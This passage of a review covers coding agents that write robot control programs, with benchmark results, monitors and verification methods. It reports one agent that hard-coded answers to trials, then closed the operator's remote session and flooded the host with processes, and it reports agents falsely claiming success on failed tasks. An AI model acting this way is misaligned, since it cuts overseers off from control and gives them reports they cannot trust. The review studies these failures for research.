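The reinforcement learning baseline is weak, and its results depend on the rewards that the researchers designed. A network trained to imitate human motion is a stronger baseline. It matched the programs at opening a door and outperformed them at carrying a bread box, 98% to 81%.

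On the real robot, the best button program succeeded in 14 of 15 trials. Another program's success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 20%, so Choi and colleagues ran the same refinement process on the robot. GPT-5.4 found that the hand was stopping a few centimetres short and added a margin. After four rounds of changes, the success rate was back at 90%, though over only ten trials. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the program never had to handle an object that a camera had missed.

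The process depends on the model finding the cause of a failure. With the slower network, the robot often pushed the box off its stand before lifting it. GPT-5.4 detected this but didn't trace it to the path of the arms. When the researchers added a short hint about the geometry, success rose from 25% to 72%.

### Searching for a program before deployment

*RHO* extends the search to a whole repository, the set of files that make up a piece of software. A coding agent edits several files at once, runs the result in a simulator and reads the errors. The system keeps the new version if it earns more reward than the version it was edited from on a small sample of trials. It also keeps versions that are best on only some of the trials, because a version with a poor average may lead to a better one later. In the main experiment, many branches of the search were dead ends, and the final program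 came from one of the few productive ones.

That program used only low-level functions and had a single attempt at each of the seven CaP-Bench tasks. It succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials, compared with 68.3% for CaP-Agent0, which keeps calling models during a trial. The gaps were much larger on some individual tasks. The fixed program was better at passing an object between two arms (86% against 20%), but worse at restacking cubes (54% against 89%) and lifting an object with two arms (53% against 74%).

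The search cost $2,821 in model use, or about $4 for each of the 700 test trials. If the robots ran the program 70,000 times, the search would cost about four cents per run. A single session with a coding agent cost $3.19, but the program it wrote succeeded in only 30% of trials.

Much of the final code handles problems. If the usual detector reports low confidence, the program tries another detector and other cameras. It accepts a grasp only if the arm can also reach the position it will lift the object to. After a failed check, it makes a new plan instead of repeating the old one.

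The search needs supervision. In a preliminary run, the researchers told an agent to stop hard-coding answers to individual trials. The agent instead closed the operator's remote session and flooded the host computer with processes. The researchers then isolated the agents from the scoring software.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its coding agent more detailed evidence about each failure by recording the inputs, outputs and images for every function call. In one case, the robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The record showed that the program kept choosing a spot too close to the table, which the navigation software rejected. The agent rewrote the program to try other directions, then saved the method as a written skill for later tasks. If repeated repairs don't help, ASPIRE tries several programs and builds on the best ones.

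On LIBERO-PRO, the agent debugs one program per task on 15 layouts, and the researchers test that program on 50 others. With Claude Opus 5.5, the programs succeeded in 99% of trials across 80 tasks, at about $18 per task on the ten tasks for which Lu and colleagues compared prices. The agent's programs also reached 100% on the CaP-Bench tasks. On peg insertion, where CaP-Agent0 never succeeded and *RHO* succeeded once in 100 trials, ASPIRE's success rate rose from 9% with Opus 4.6 to 100% with Opus 5.5. A program written in advance can therefore insert a peg, at least in simulation. In ASPIRE's household tests, the agent wrote each block of code after seeing the result of the last one, so those results are not evidence for fixed programs.

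*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the program a stricter form called Graph as Policy, a graph whose nodes are skills such as finding an object or planning a movement. Some connections carry data from one node to the next, and others determine which branch runs, depending on a condition. Every node has declared input and output types, so software can reject badly connected graphs before they run.

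Graph as Policy is for repetitive work in a known place, such as packing groceries, where engineers have models of the objects and know roughly where they will be. The system uses this information to build a simulation and rehearse the task in it. In a popcorn-making task, the first graph succeeded in 33% of simulated trials. Over ten rounds, the agents changed the grasping method, aimed for the pan's handle and adjusted where the pan went on the stove, which raised success to 94%. The real robot then made popcorn in 18 of 20 trials. It also completed all 25 single-item grocery orders and packed 28 of 30 items.

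A program fixed in advance can still run slowly. The real robot took 67 seconds on average to pick up and place one item, including 14 seconds to locate the item and the basket. In simulation, tuning raised the rate from 50 to 124 orders an hour, still below the 500 that the researchers give as the industry standard. Their graphs query vision-language models and plan movements during the run, and both add time. The humanoid's program doesn't need those queries because motion capture supplies the positions.

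### Situations outside the rehearsal

All these programs did well in conditions like those the agents had practised in. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested programs in less familiar conditions in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*. They had ASPIRE, RHO and Graph as Policy, all using Claude Sonnet 5.5, refine programs on the original LIBERO tasks. They then froze the programs and changed object positions, camera views and backgrounds. In some tests the scene changed while the robot was working.

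| System | All changed scenes | Scenes that change during the run | All changed scenes, after adversarial practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | 61% | 48% | 81% |
| RHO | 48% | 38% | 63% |
| Graph as Policy | 47% | 40% | 61% |

On LIBERO-PRO alone, ASPIRE's programs scored 52%. In Lu and colleagues' own test, which let the agent practise on the changed tasks, Sonnet 5.5 reached 99% on one group of them. The groups don't match exactly, but most of this gap is probably due to whether the agent had seen that kind of change before. In *Robotics Harness Optimization* (*RHO*), Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues also developed their program using only unchanged tasks, and it averaged 45% on LIBERO-PRO. Its lowest score was 12%, on tasks in the "object" group where objects had swapped places. CaP-Agent0, which writes code during the task, scored 22% on those tasks.

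The last column shows the effect of adding a second agent that tries to make the program fail. This agent looks for a weak point in the code and builds a scene to exploit it. For example, if the program locates an object only at the start, the second agent can move the object halfway through. The first agent then repairs the program, and the system keeps the repair only if the program still works in earlier scenes.

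The adversary helped most when it could read the program's code. On 12 tasks with ASPIRE, it then raised success by 14.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 when it saw only records of past runs. Random scenes added nothing. On a real arm, a program developed only on the original simulated scene put a can in a box in 8 of 20 trials, and in none when the box moved. After development with the adversary, it succeeded in every trial in both conditions, but in only 14 of 20 when something hid the can from the main camera.

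Code that stays fixed is useful to inspect even if the inspector is another model, though a search for failures can't prove that none remain. People also benefit, but only if the program is short, because a repository with many files takes much longer to check. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) produced a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft, and a reader can see in the code the speed and height at which each engine fires. The program landed in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a trained network, although the network had a higher average score.

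### Writing code during the task

Jia and colleagues argue that programs written in advance must express every decision as an explicit rule, which is hard when nobody knows how an attempt will fail. Their system, Agent as Policy, keeps a general-purpose coding agent in control until the task ends. The agent can request camera images with depth measurements, read the robot's position, move the gripper or joints to a target, and open or close the gripper. A separate controller calculates the joint movements and keeps them within set limits.

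Between observations, the agent writes whatever programs it needs. While holding a pin for an assembly task, it wrote code that fitted a flat surface to the depth measurements of the pin's head, then calculated the pin's tilt and where the gripper should go. The robot reported that it hadn't quite reached that position, so the agent adjusted the target and continued. In another run, a tube fell over whenever the gripper released it. The agent started picking it up at a 15-degree tilt, which left the tube upright when the wrist came down near the table.

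A program written in advance could include this manoeuvre only if its author had expected the tube to fall. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of the eight task settings. In the eighth, folding in both ends of a towel at once, it succeeded in three of five trials.

### The three systems on one robot

Jia and colleagues also ran ASPIRE and Graph as Policy on their own robot arm:

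| Task | Graph as Policy | ASPIRE | Agent as Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs of parts | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

All three systems used GPT-6 Astra with the same reasoning effort and the same software for moving the arm, but the conditions were not equal. ASPIRE practised in simulation and then on the real robot, while Graph as Policy practised only in simulation. Agent as Policy had no practice, but it could look again, change its code and retry for up to two hours in each trial. Jia and colleagues also had to adapt ASPIRE and Graph as Policy to a robot that neither system was built for.

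The results for Graph as Policy are weak evidence about fixed programs in general, because its graphs had succeeded in only 12 of 75 trials in simulation. ASPIRE is a better test. Its programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 real ones, even after revision on the robot. The trials are few, but the drop is large and agrees with Yoo and colleagues' results on unfamiliar scenes.

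When ASPIRE's program for two pairs worked, it took 2.9 minutes and needed no calls to the coding model. Agent as Policy took 9.2 minutes and cost $4.47 per run. Preparing ASPIRE's program had cost $18.90 and taken about an hour, so a reliable version would have been cheaper overall from the fifth run. The program succeeded in only two of five attempts, which was too unreliable for the saving to matter.

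### Batches that can stop early

In Agent as Policy, the robot spends most of its time waiting for the model, which has to respond after every command before the robot does anything else. Jia and colleagues reduced the number of responses by letting the agent submit a short sequence of measurements, arm movements and gripper commands. The software runs the sequence step by step. If a measurement fails or the arm doesn't reach its target, the software stops and sends the agent the latest observations.

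| Task | Time, original | Time, batched | Cost, original | Cost, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs | 37.2 min | 7.6 min | $16.62 | $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid | 21.6 min | 10.0 min | $11.69 | $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 20.6 min | 6.6 min | $9.92 | $2.82 |
| Turn six dice | 37.9 min | 17.1 min | $21.07 | $7.52 |
| Throw at a target | 11.1 min | 3.6 min | $8.24 | $1.69 |

These are averages over successful trials. The faster version succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, so batching doesn't seem to have made the robot less reliable. Some of the savings also come from the new version's ready-made software for turning points in an image into positions. The agent no longer has to write that geometry itself, and it can reuse a position until contact with the object makes the measurement doubtful.

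A batch is a temporally extended action, called an option in older reinforcement learning theory. Its policy is the list of steps, and it ends when the list is finished or a check fails. Agent as Policy at first gave the model control after almost every action, and became several times faster when the model committed to longer sequences of actions. Unlike an action chunk, a batch can take a measurement and use the result in its next movement.

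The interruption theorem supports stopping a plan when continuing it is worth less than choosing again. The software can't estimate either value, so it treats a failed step as a sign that the plan no longer fits. This test takes little computation, but it misses changes that don't cause a step to fail. If an assembled pair falls over on the other side of the table, the software continues the batch unless one of the steps happens to measure that pair.

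Broader checks can still be much faster than a model's response. In a profiled run of *RoboMATCH* (2026), which monitors batches while the robot executes them, each check took 0.28 seconds on average and each model response took 28 seconds. The robot finished in 113 batches, compared with 222 for the baseline. The number of batches varies a lot, though, and another run on the same layout took 179.

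*Code as Tactile Supervisor* (2026) measured when it is worth writing a program at all. Suppose a model takes time T to write a program, the program then takes time p for each decision, and asking the model instead takes time m for each decision. The program saves time once the number of decisions N satisfies

N > T / (m − p)

In five simulated tasks that used touch sensors, using a program took less total decision time than asking the model each time once the robot had made about 17 to 25 decisions. At 200 decisions, the program reduced the total by about 90%. By this measure, a robot that needs only ten decisions should ask the model each time. A program that runs at 50 hertz makes 25 decisions in half a second.

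### Keeping the code that worked

An agent that rewrites its code can also save it for the next run. Jia and colleagues had an agent record successful grasps, corrections and reusable programs after each trial. With the fifth version of these notes, building a pyramid took 18% less time and 31% fewer tokens than without notes. Most of the waiting remained because the agent still had to read the notes and find the blocks in their new positions.

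Computation time falls much more if the agent turns its first success into a complete program. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent's first success at an air fryer task took 72 minutes of computation and 3 minutes of robot movement. A later run of the saved program took 18 seconds of computation.

*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) compared three ways of controlling real robots. A fixed program, which an agent had developed through physical trials, took a median of 3.0 minutes to stack five blocks and reset the scene. Across stacking and tic-tac-toe, writing code during the task took 4.6 to 5.0 times as long as running the fixed program, and choosing one action at a time took 9.9 to 11.5 times as long. The fixed program responded to new observations and included recovery steps, but it could handle only the conditions its code covered.

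A robot could run the saved program first and call the agent only if the program fails. If the program takes a minutes and succeeds with probability p, and the agent takes b minutes, the average time is a + (1 − p)b. This is shorter than always using the agent if p is greater than a/b. For assembling two pairs, ASPIRE's program takes 2.9 minutes and Agent as Policy takes 9.2, so running the program first saves time if it succeeds more than 32% of the time. It succeeded in two of five trials. For the pyramid, the threshold is 43%, and ASPIRE's program succeeded once in ten trials. The calculation leaves out the time needed to prepare the program. It also assumes that a failed attempt takes no longer than a successful one and does no damage, and that the robot can tell that it has failed.

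## How do these programs fail, and does anyone notice?

A robot can call a coding agent after a program fails only if something detects the failure. Some faults stop the program with an error message. With others, every function returns normally, but a cup that should be on a shelf ends up on the floor. The table shows seven ways a program can fail at this task.

| Failure | Example | Does an error message appear? |
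|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't run | The program uses a variable that it never defined | Yes |
| The program calls something that doesn't exist | It calls `lift_cup`, but the library has no such function | Yes |
| A loop never ends | The arm keeps reaching for a cup that has rolled out of range | Only if there is a time limit |
| A branch is missing | The program never checks whether the shelf is full | Rarely |
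| A spatial estimate is wrong | The estimated position of the handle is 2 cm off | Only if the arm can't get there |
| The motion is correct but lacks the intended effect | The gripper closes in the right place and the cup slips out | Rarely |
| The agent wrongly believes that it has finished | It reports success because the gripper opened above the shelf | No |

Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so even an obvious fault like an undefined variable may stop the program while a robot arm is holding a cup in mid-air.

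### Faults in the code

The first four kinds of failure are common in the results of RoboEval, a benchmark for robots that run errands in a building. In *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) had five language models write programs from eight functions, such as `go_to`, `ask` and `pick`. In one task, the robot has to offer everyone in the offices a cupcake, a ham sandwich, a doughnut or beef jerky, then come back and report how many people chose something savoury.

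RoboEval runs each program in several simulated worlds, where people may be in different places and give different answers. In each world, it records every function call and checks this record, or trace, against that world's rules. For example, if the robot must visit every office before it reports a number, a program that skipped the offices and guessed the right number would fail.

GPT-4's most common Python error was an undefined variable, while programs by StarCoder, an open model, often got stuck in loops until they timed out. Models also told the robot to go to places or pick up objects that didn't exist. These errors made up about a third of GPT-3.5's impossible robot commands and four-fifths of StarCoder's. Some programs lacked a needed conditional branch, so they asked a question in an empty room or told the robot to pick up an object when it was already holding one.

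The instruction that failed most often was "Come back and tell me". Many programs didn't save the robot's starting location before it left, so they couldn't send it back there. Some made up a destination, such as a kitchen that the instruction never mentioned. The models didn't have this problem when the instruction named the place, as in "return to the mail room".

Hu and colleagues tested five wordings of each of the 16 tasks and collected 50 programs per wording from each model. Success varied widely between wordings of the same task. Changing "ask" to "inquire" was apparently enough to make some models miss the `ask` function. All 50 of GPT-4's programs were wrong for one of the 80 prompts, and all 50 of StarCoder's were wrong for 39. An average score doesn't show that a person who happens to choose a bad wording may get a faulty program every time.

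Hu and colleagues also tried running each program in five random worlds and requesting a new one if it crashed or gave an impossible command. This check helped all five models, but it can't catch a program that runs without errors and does the wrong thing.

### Faults that raise no error

These models are now old, and current ones write code that runs far more reliably. Their remaining mistakes are often spatial. A robot can reach for the wrong point because of a code error, such as the misordered quaternion in CaP-Bench, or because the model misread the scene.

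*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility with 90 simulated puzzles, such as separating two hooked parts or passing a part through a gap barely wider than itself. In one version, the coding agent could read the exact state of the simulator and restart at any time. In the other, it had cameras, joint readings and a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 86% of the puzzles in the first version and 43% in the second.

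The researchers then took 15 puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had solved only with full access, and gave it back some of the missing information. With cameras alone, it succeeded in 24% of new attempts. Exact positions added 4 percentage points and exact shapes added 13, but the two together added 36. This makes sense for a tight gap, because the agent has to know where a part's edges are, which depends on both its position and its shape.

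The model can also pick the wrong object. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), instructions identify objects by their location. In 23 to 29% of episodes, programs by three leading models acted on an object the instruction didn't refer to. Two small open models did so in only 7 to 9% of episodes, mainly because they rarely got far enough to choose an object.

Sometimes the robot doesn't carry out a reasonable command. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) describes an arm that stopped 6 to 7 centimetres short of its target. The software kept running for more than 1,000 control steps without reporting that the target was out of reach.

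### CodeActionBench

*CodeActionBench*, from September 2026, has the most detailed record of where such attempts fail. Its 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot include stacking bowls, hanging up a mug and opening a microwave. The agent gets colour images but no depth measurements, object detector or grasp proposals. It has to pick out points in the images, and the software does the geometry. For example, the agent can move a camera on the robot's wrist, mark the same corner of a box in images taken before and after the move, and have the software calculate where the two lines of sight meet.

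The agent can call functions directly or combine them in Python, within limits on the number of calls and on simulated time. A call that runs a whole program counts as one call. After each attempt, a hidden verifier checks whether it succeeded. For 21 tasks, the verifier checks the final state of the scene, and for the other four it also checks for an event such as a bell press. Reference solutions, written with privileged information about the scene, completed every task within the limits.

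The researchers tested nine combinations of model and harness three times on each task, for a total of 675 attempts. Seven combinations used the same reference harness. The last column of the table counts failed attempts in which the agent claimed success.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 73.3% | 22 | 15 | 3 of 20 failures |
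| Claude Opus 5 (reference) | 49.3% | 19 | 7 | 13 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 45.3% | 14 | 9 | 11 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20.0% | 8 | 3 | 19 of 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.0% | 9 | 1 | 9 of 63 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 14.7% | 6 | 2 | 6 of 64 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 | 1 | 5 of 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.0% | 5 | 0 | 7 of 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.7% | 2 | 0 | 1 of 73 |

Python errors affected only 10 of GPT-6 Astra's 2,167 programs, or 0.46%, and at most 8.9% of any other model's. Movements failed much more often. GPT-6 Astra's didn't finish 14.8% of the time, usually because the motion planner rejected the target or the arm stalled. Across all nine combinations, the simulation had already advanced during about two-thirds of the unfinished movements, so rerunning the program might start from a changed scene.

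To find where each attempt went wrong, the researchers marked the regions that the gripper had to reach and the intermediate results it had to achieve. They then assigned each of the 491 failures to the earliest stage at which something clearly went wrong:

- In 280, they couldn't confirm that the gripper had reached the right region.
- In 77, they couldn't confirm that the robot had control of the object.
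- In 122, the robot reached the right region but didn't achieve the result there, or achieved it and later undid it.
- In 6, only the final position of the gripper was wrong.
- In 6, the records didn't settle the matter.

Stronger models tended to fail later. With GPT-6 Astra, 8 of 20 failures were in the first group, and most of the others involved losing an object or reaching the right place but not completing the step. The six weakest combinations each had 34 to 51 failures in the first group.

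These stages don't identify causes. A gripper may never reach the right region because the model misjudged a position or because the attempt ran out of calls. The five combinations that used programs least hit the call limit in 57% of attempts, compared with 6% for the other four. Those four were also the most successful, which is another sign that programs help partly by getting more done per call. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash made 87% of its calls through programs and still succeeded in only a fifth of attempts.

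GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also measured positions differently. GPT-6 Astra compared images from a moving camera in all 75 attempts. Opus 5 usually felt for surfaces with the gripper (in 71 attempts with one harness and 67 with the other). Touching an object can move it, but the benchmark can't show how much the choice of method contributed to GPT-6 Astra's lead.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

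GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks at least once but only 15 of them in all three attempts. The starting scene was identical each time, so the difference came from randomness in the model's output and small variations in motion planning. New layouts would probably make the results less consistent.

If every task had the same 73.3% chance of success, about 10 tasks would be expected to have three successes and 24 or 25 to have at least one. The actual figures were 15 and 22, so GPT-6 Astra was quite dependable on some tasks and poor at others. Three successes are still weak evidence that a task is safe to leave to the robot, since a program that works 70% of the time will succeed three times in a row about a third of the time.

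Which harness worked better for Claude Opus 5 depends on the measure. The model had almost the same number of successful attempts with each, 37 and 34. With the reference harness, it solved five more tasks at least once, but it succeeded on every attempt at two fewer tasks. The number of tasks solved at least once matters more if somebody can check the work and ask for another try, but a robot that works unattended needs to succeed every time.

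### False claims of success

At the end of an attempt, the agent in *CodeActionBench* can submit a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, wrongly claimed success in three and ran out of simulated time in the other three. Overall, 3 of its 57 claims of success (about 5%) were false, which is the error rate that matters to someone who hears only the claim. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 27% with each of the two harnesses.

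The low counts for weaker models in the table don't show that they judged their work well. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a verdict in only 5 of 75 attempts because it nearly always ran out of calls first. Across all nine combinations, the agent claimed success in 74 of the 146 failed attempts that ended with a verdict.

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also found that agents frequently declared success when the failure was visible, although they could have given up instead. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 30 tasks that included finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card. Checking each action didn't solve the problem, because a robot can place every block successfully and still build the tower in the wrong order.

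Some false claims of completion are disagreements about what counts as finished. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, the model failed in 63 of 800 episodes, and in 25 of these it declared the task complete too early. In one example, it pushed a cube onto the target with a stick and stopped while still holding the stick, but the benchmark required an open gripper at the end.

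An agent may also rely too heavily on its program's log. *Fly-by-Code* (2026) tested coding agents on drones that handle objects, and some agents took an open gripper as proof that an object was in the right place. The paper's own system looks for visual and physical evidence before it makes a claim. In 60 trials, it claimed success 50 times and was wrong five times.

A separate vision-language model could act as the judge, but these models aren't very reliable either. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model correctly identifies, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. On assembly tasks, where the outcome may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model exceeded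 0.60.

Suppose a robot's program succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, and a judge correctly identifies 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures. The judge catches 23 of the 30 failures and misses seven. It also raises 16 false alarms, so about two in five of its alarms make the robot repeat finished work. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to label a run successful when the evidence is unclear, so in practice a judge may miss more failures, though it would also raise fewer false alarms. Asking for more reasoning didn't remove this tendency. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised the best score by 2.3 percentage points. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the best current judges may do better.

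### Catching a failure as it happens

Checking the outcome only at the end is too late for some failures, such as the crashes that GPT-4's programs caused in up to 4% of LaMPilot's scenes. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) instead has a model write a second program that monitors the robot as it works.

Their example is a robot that has to carry a lobster in a pan to the stove. GPT-4o first lists conditions for the current step, such as keeping the pan level. Another network finds the relevant parts in the camera images, and the software reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces that it can follow from frame to frame. GPT-4o then writes code that tests the conditions. Here is a simplified version, with a made-up limit on distance:

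```python
def check(pan, lobster):
    if tilt_in_degrees(pan) > 15:
        return False, "the pan is tilting"
    if distance(pan, lobster) > 0.15:
        return False, "the lobster has left the pan"
    return True, ""
```

If a test fails, the robot stops, and GPT-4o receives the message and plans again. The first test can prevent an accident, while the second only detects one. Both tests run continuously without further calls to GPT-4o.

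Zhou and colleagues attached the monitor to a trained network in a simulator and disrupted the network's work. They compared the monitor with two systems that ask a model about the scene, one after each step and the other repeatedly during the step. Each result covers 60 episodes.

| Task | No monitor | Questions after each step | Questions during the step | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
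| Stack blocks, with a 30% chance of a drop at each time step | 22% | 75% | 77% | 88% |
| Stack blocks, with placements up to 3 cm off | 15% | 40% | 40% | 63% |
| Sweep away half of the blocks | 0% | 18% | 17% | 75% |

These are task success rates, and the paper gives no detection rate. Zhou and colleagues argue that a detection rate doesn't apply to code that runs continuously, and that there is no standard for scoring warnings about failures that haven't happened yet. But a low success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that misses a failure from one that stops for no reason, since both may run out of time. The monitor also has the overtaking program's weakness of testing only the conditions its author thought of.

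Later systems address some of these limits. *VLCP* (2026) points out that Code-as-Monitor can trigger a retry but doesn't correct the code that caused the failure, so *VLCP* rewrites the control program at regular intervals during the task. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) derives its conditions from recordings of normal runs instead of having a model generate them. *DiMuRe* (2026) intercepts a program's calls to the arm and gripper. After a grasp, for example, it checks whether the object moves with the gripper, which would catch the cup that slipped out. One of the monitors listed in *Towards Agentic Robots* can report "unknown" when evidence is missing, such as when a camera's view is blocked.

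Published detection rates are still modest. *RAFAIL* (2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative it tested. *OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, the fast model from the motorway tests, to check a list of conditions against recent camera images. It beat an earlier detector by 3.1 to 10.3 percentage points on four sets of recordings. Finding when something first went wrong was harder, and an alarm that comes much later may be of little use if the robot has already dropped the pen it was carrying. On one set, *OLED* placed the start of the failure within 25 video frames in 38.75% of cases, up from 23.75%.

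### How trained policies fail

A VLA fails by moving in ways that don't complete the task, rather than by calling a missing function or getting stuck in a Python loop, and its failures can be hard to explain. In *RoboARC*, four trained policies touched the right object in 32 to 61% of episodes but solved none of the 18 puzzles they attempted. Comparing them with coding agents is harsh because they weren't trained on such puzzles, but the result also gives little sign of what went wrong after contact.

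Engineers can monitor a trained policy from outside, as they can a program. *CARE* (2026) checks the geometry of the gripper, object and target when a policy closes or opens the gripper. Other monitors check for warning signs in the network's internal state or for sudden disagreement between successive action chunks. Navasardyan and colleagues note that such monitors depend on a particular policy, and that those using the network's internal state become less accurate with new objects, different lighting or a reworded instruction.

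A program's trace can narrow the search for a failure's cause to a particular function call and its inputs. This worked well in ASPIRE's radio task because the fault was in the code, where the agent could fix it. But if a cup slips because it is wet, the trace may contain only correct positions and successful calls, in which case it is no more informative than a VLA's output.

*Fly-by-Code* measured both effects on its six drone tasks. The code-writing system CaP-X succeeded in 19 of 60 trials alone and in 29 when it also received execution traces. The paper's own system, which searched for evidence the program hadn't recorded, succeeded in 45.

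## Can a generated program be verified before it runs?

The monitors in the previous section find a fault only once the robot is moving, but a program is text that people and software can also check before it runs. Anyone can read the five-stage overtaking program in a minute but may overlook that it never rechecks the gap while the car is moving left. A tester can run it in 1,000 simulated scenes and learn what it does in those scenes. A proof covers every case that a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings allows, including cases nobody thought of, but it applies to the real car only if the model accurately describes the car and its surroundings.

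### Checks on the text

The checks that take the least computation inspect the code without running it. Software turns the code into a syntax tree, a nested representation of its statements, and searches the tree for suspicious patterns. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 such checks for generated control code. They look for imports, unguarded divisions, outputs outside the permitted range and paths through the code that return nothing. They also flag programs that keep hidden values from one call to the next, as some of the generated programs did.

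A check can also limit a program to a list of permitted functions, which would catch the call to the non-existent `lift_cup`. It is less useful for values that depend on the scene. The LaMPilot program that set a target speed of 168 kilometres per hour based it on another car's speed, which can't be known from the code alone. If a model left out the first loop of the overtaking program, the car would move left without waiting for a gap, but the code would still be valid and call only permitted functions.

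### Trial runs

Simulation can reveal such mistakes. In *RoboCritics* (2026), GPT-4o writes a program for a robot arm, and software examines the resulting trajectory before the program goes to the physical robot. One check measures the distances between parts of the arm to find places where it could pinch someone. GPT-4o receives the results and proposes corrections, which the user can inspect and approve.

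Trial runs can't easily show that a failure is rare. A program that fails in 1% of scenes still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random scenes, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So 300 runs without a failure are reasonable evidence for a failure rate below 1%, but a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. The scenes also have to resemble the real ones. ASPIRE's assembly and block-building programs, for example, did far better in simulation than on a real arm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* concludes from a range of studies that checking the text, or only that the code runs, overstates how often a program is physically correct.

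### Why no checker can handle all of Python

A proof would avoid the need for thousands of runs, but no method can prove or disprove a rule for every possible program. Take this one, where `some_program` can be any code that contains no lane changes:

```python
some_program()
set_target_lane(left_lane)
```

The last line changes lane without testing for a gap, but it runs only if `some_program` finishes. A checker that could always determine whether a program makes an untested lane change could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

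Proofs about particular programs are still possible if the checker accepts a smaller language, rejects some safe programs, or sometimes gives no answer. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts only a restricted form of Python, without arbitrary `while` loops, and also rejects some safe programs. It checks the plans of software agents that send messages or isolate computers from a network, but the method would be much the same for robots. The checker assumes that the remaining loops may repeat any number of times, so it doesn't miss a violation that appears only after many repeats, but it may reject a plan because of a path that the real code could never take.

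This restriction would be expensive for a robot, because the overtaking program consists mostly of `while` loops that wait for something in traffic.

State machines and behaviour trees still let a program wait, but restrict it in other ways. A state machine has a fixed number of stages and rules for switching between them. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, and the software goes through the tree again at every time step, or tick. Each part returns a status of success, failure or still running. A tree for overtaking could test on every tick whether the left lane is still free. Fu and colleagues mention Code-BT, which turns generated programs into behaviour trees, in their survey *Code as Agent Harness*.

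A program restricted to a checkable format can't use lists that grow without limit or functions that call themselves. Calculations such as finding the midpoint between two bowls have to go inside the individual actions, which aren't checked. Using such a format also doesn't by itself prove that the program is correct. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026), the researchers had to check a model's behaviour trees by hand, and they call the lack of an automatic proof the "Verification Gap".

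Another approach allows general loops but requires the model to supply statements about them that a verifier can check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a model writes code in Dafny and states what must be true before and after each function and throughout each loop. Dafny checks these statements before it compiles the code. To prove that a loop ends, a verifier generally needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass. A loop that waits for a gap in traffic has no such quantity, because other drivers decide when the gap opens.

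### From a program to an automaton

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) presents software that converts robot programs into finite automata, state machines that a standard tool can check. The software builds a syntax tree, turns each `if` or `while` into a small automaton by a fixed rule, and joins these automata together. It can't convert code it has no rule for.

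The automaton also needs surroundings to react to. The researchers allow every combination of true and false for the robot's observations, and any combination can follow any other. A program called a model checker then searches all the ways in which the robot and its surroundings could behave together. It compares them with rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step". Their rule for pedestrians is

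G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

In words, whenever the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not issue a driving command at the next step.

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a program that turns right at a junction and got two different ones. The first stopped for a pedestrian, then drove on without looking again. The model checker rejected it and returned a counterexample in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop. When the researchers ran this program on a wheeled robot, the robot drove while a pedestrian was in view. The second program passed the check and behaved safely.

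They also prove that verified programs remain safe when run one after another, provided no violation can occur where one ends and the next begins. For example, if one program ends just as a pedestrian appears and the next begins with a driving command, the sequence breaks the rule even though each program obeys it alone.

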